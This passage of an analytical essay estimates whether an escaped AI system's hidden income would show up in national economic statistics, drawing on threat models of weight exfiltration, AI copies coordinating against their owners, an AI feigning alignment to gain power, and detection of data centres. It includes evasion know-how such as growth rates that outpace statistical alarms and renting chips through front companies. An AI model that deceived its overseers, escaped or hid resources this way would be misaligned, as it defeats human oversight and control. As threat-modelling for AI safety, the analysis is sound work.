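A reader called Hoagy interpreted the example as growth of 5 percent for the fund and 10 percent for the employee, and calculated 189 years instead of 13. That is slightly too low, because Hoagy treated the employee as gaining a full 5 percent on the fund each year. The employee's relative gain is 1.10/1.05, or about 4.8 percent, so

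years = ln 10,000 ÷ ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 198

Hoagy's interpretation fits the usual meaning of a growth rate better. It also means catching up would be much harder, since an AI system that earned only good investment returns would need two centuries to do it. But Hoagy points out that a fund can grow much faster by attracting other people's money than by investing its own, as the asset manager BlackRock did.

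Xu and Shulman do not conclude that the employee is harmless, because the fund's value also lies in its secret trading strategies. An employee who knows them might take closer to 10 percent of the fund's wealth than 0.01 percent. Likewise, an AI system that copied its own weights out of the company that trained it would take the company's most valuable product.

They imagine a company that spends $1 trillion to train such a system. The system escapes and offers its weights to a competitor. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model would be worth one to three times its training cost, that competition would halve the available profits, and that the buyer would win 10 to 50 percent of the market. The weights would then be worth

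lowest value = $1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.1 = $50 billion

highest value = $3 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $750 billion

Xu and Shulman put the upper end at $1.5 trillion, but their assumptions give only $750 billion, and even that may be too high. Another reader, Ben Pace, objected that two sellers can undercut each other until hardly any profit is left. Xu replied that he was unsure how this would work out in practice.

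The same assumptions give a range of $25 million to $375 million when applied to the $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. A buyer might pay less if it could get a similar model another way. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese company MiniMax spent only $141 million on research computing in a year, though on models less advanced than OpenAI's.

A stolen copy of an AI model is not a financial asset, so it would not appear in the Federal Reserve's financial accounts. An AI system could therefore possess something worth hundreds of millions of dollars before it had earned anything. Selling the copy would be easier to notice, because the buyer would have to raise the money and explain where its new model came from.

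Other readers of Xu and Shulman's essay reject the comparison of fortunes. Donald Hobson argues that a capable AI system could sabotage a richer opponent, steal from it, or trick it into using its resources to benefit the system. Daniel Kokotajlo adds that the copy still inside the company could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans. He compares the escaped copy to the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors who defeated far larger populations.

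Their objection depends on how capable the AI is. If it could reliably deceive a general or a chief executive, its own wealth would matter little. If it were about as capable as a skilled person, it would find it as hard as a person would to defeat an organisation with 10,000 times its resources, unless it could make very many copies of itself.

### A population of agents

In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that such copies could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people, if their numbers and resources rivalled humanity's. The argument is not independent of the hedge fund example, because Karnofsky discussed his essay with Shulman, and Open Philanthropy paid for the essay by Xu.

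Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers used for training could then provide

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

of one copy's work. A company could use them to run 300 million copies for a year, which is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

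Today's training runs are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By Karnofsky's method, that much computation could run about 160,000 copies for a year. But companies now buy far more chips than a single training run needs. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones. The lower estimate is about a tenth of Karnofsky's population, although these agents cannot yet do everything a remote worker can.

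Computing for a population of 300 million AIs would cost $2.6 trillion a year at $1 an hour each. An escaped AI system could hardly buy that much without its suppliers noticing.

But the AI copies might not have to pay for their own computing. Karnofsky expects people to create most of the copies, because they are profitable to use, and warns that the copies could later coordinate against their owners. The companies that own them would already have bought and declared the computing, so the national accounts would show a large, profitable AI industry, and there would be no hidden income to detect.

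He also considers a world in which people keep most computers away from advanced AI. A single escaped system would begin with very little, but it could make a few copies of itself, recruit human helpers, earn money and rent more servers. To an outsider, it might look like a group of people running a trading firm. How dangerous it became would depend on how quickly it could grow without anyone noticing.

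### Hiding gets in the way of growing

Turchin argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that an escaped AI system would have to hide, improve itself and accumulate resources, and that each task interferes with the others. A large training run would make the system easier to find, but without one it would have no advantage over other AI systems. Accumulating money and computers would also attract attention, and would take effort away from self-improvement.

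The system could do the tasks one at a time, but this would be slow, and meanwhile AI companies would keep improving their own models with far more computing power. Turchin compares an escaped system to an AI startup that must also hide its owner and its goals.

One reply is that training runs are easy to keep secret, since outsiders know no details of the runs at startups such as SSI and Thinking Machines. Turchin accepts the point but adds that data centres presumably know who their customers are. The startups also have known founders and investors, so they keep their methods secret but not their existence. An AI system with a convincing human front might do the same.

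If investors are as alert as Xu and Shulman assume, an escaped system would also face rivals. They quote Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argues that if someone can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, someone else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train a slightly weaker one. These rivals would be almost as capable as the escaped system, with more money and no need to hide.

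Turchin thinks the more dangerous system is one that never escapes. It would pretend to share its owner's goals and help a billionaire or an AI company gain power, while having full access to the company's computers. Everything it earned would belong to the company and appear in the accounts under the company's name, so it could grow without having to hide its earnings.

### Nine doublings

If a hidden AI system could grow despite these obstacles, the time it stayed below the threshold would depend on its growth rate. An income of $1 billion a year would have to double about 9.1 times to reach $557 billion (log₂ 557 ≈ 9.1).

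| Growth in hidden income | Doublings a year | Years from $1 billion to $557 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a year | 0.14 | 66 |
| Doubling every year | 1 | 9.1 |
| As fast as Aum Shinrikyo's wealth, 1989–1995 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| As fast as Anthropic's computing costs | 2 | 4.6 |
| Doubling every four months | 3 | 3.0 |

Two of these rates come from real organisations. Japanese police estimated that Aum Shinrikyo's wealth grew from ¥430 million in 1989 to ¥100 billion in 1995, according to a press report reproduced in the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack*. That is 2.5-fold growth a year. The money came from possessions that members handed over and from businesses such as yoga lessons and computer services. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion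 in the third quarter of 2026.

Both organisations grew openly. Aum Shinrikyo was a registered religious body with thousands of members, and Anthropic has investors and paying customers. A hidden AI system would have to grow without publicity or outside investors, or find people willing to invest in a front organisation. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that an organisation could grow like this without openly asking for money.

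If a hidden system did grow that fast, the statistics would give little warning. The chance of an alarm is 9 percent three doublings before the threshold, 15 percent two doublings before, and 34 percent one doubling before, at about $280 billion a year.

If hidden income doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold a year. Starting at $1 billion in the first year, it would reach $8 billion in the second, $64 billion in the third and $512 billion in the fourth. The chance of an alarm would be 9 percent in the third year and 74 percent in the fourth. BEA normally publishes its first figure for a year's GDI in late March of the next year. By then, hidden income would be running at about 1.7 times its rate at the end of December, and the revisions would not yet be out.

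Slower growth would give analysts more time, but a system whose income doubled every year would have collected a total of $511 billion before the year it earned $512 billion. That would pay for every item in the cost table several times over.

Better statistics would help less than one might expect. If economists could explain 97 percent of the variance in the gap between GDP and GDI, the threshold would fall to about $100 billion, but a system's income would reach it only 2.5 doublings earlier. That is two and a half years for a system that doubled its income every year, and ten months for one that doubled it every four months.

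Growth this fast would probably stop before it reached the threshold, because the system would run out of customers or computing power. But if it stopped at $50 billion a year, it might never show up in the national accounts.

### Costs that buy something visible

The $38 billion data centre could go unnoticed in the national accounts, but the building itself would be hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the size and cost of the largest AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies build them. It learns about new sites from company announcements, news reports and social media posts, and sometimes finds them by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, its researchers found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

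These methods show that a building exists, who probably owns it and roughly how much computing power it contains, but not what the computers are doing. An AI system that secretly used part of a known data centre would not change the satellite image.

It could also build a smaller data centre. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, capital costs of $35 billion and the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At the same ratio, 10,000 chips would need about 16 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a large data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, so this one would cost roughly $136 million a year. A smaller site would probably cost more per megawatt, but would be less likely to appear in a database of the world's largest data centres.

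Most of the money spent on a data centre goes to a few equipment suppliers. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, an earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power includes $30 billion for computer hardware. The hardware sellers and the electricity provider would have records of a large buyer even if it avoided publicity. Renting 10,000 chips through several front companies would be less visible, since each cloud provider would know only about its own share.

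The cheaper actions in the table left much less physical evidence. The September 2001 hijackers spent money on ordinary things such as travel and flying lessons. Most of the money for a cyber operation goes on people's time, and if AI agents took over the work, it would go on rented computing instead. Aum Shinrikyo did build production facilities for its weapons, but its status as a legally recognised religious organisation made the authorities slower to investigate.

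How visible the money is therefore depends more on what it buys than on how much there is. To run hundreds of thousands of copies on its own computers, an AI system would need buildings, power lines and suppliers. It would need none of these for a single cyberattack, which the cloud provider and the target would be best placed to notice.

### Does Aum Shinrikyo's failure show that money matters little?

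Stratfor calls Aum Shinrikyo's programme the most ambitious attempt by any non-state group to develop weapons of mass destruction, but says it had only limited success despite years of work. The cult's subway attack killed at least 12 people. The September 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 and cost about one-seventieth of the $30 million assumed for the cult's programme.

Police estimated that the cult had ¥100 billion, worth roughly $1 billion at the exchange rate of the time and more than 30 times what it spent on weapons. Its members also included trained scientists. Its failures suggest that a large budget and formal qualifications are not enough, and that practical experience and good judgement also matter.

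These two cases do not show that money makes no difference. The 2001 attackers chose a method that needed little money, while Aum Shinrikyo chose a difficult one that a poorer group could not have attempted. A larger budget lets a group try more things and recover from mistakes. Most cost figures for terrorist attacks also come from attacks that investigators studied because they succeeded, so the comparison leaves out cheap plots that failed.

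The cult's failures are also an uncertain guide to what an AI system could do with $30 million. If the cult failed because its members lacked knowledge that a capable AI system has, such a system might achieve much more with the same money. If it failed because difficult physical work takes practice and many attempts, an AI system that depended on human helpers might do no better. Either way, the $30 million would be too small to notice in the US accounts, at about one part in 7,500 of the noise.
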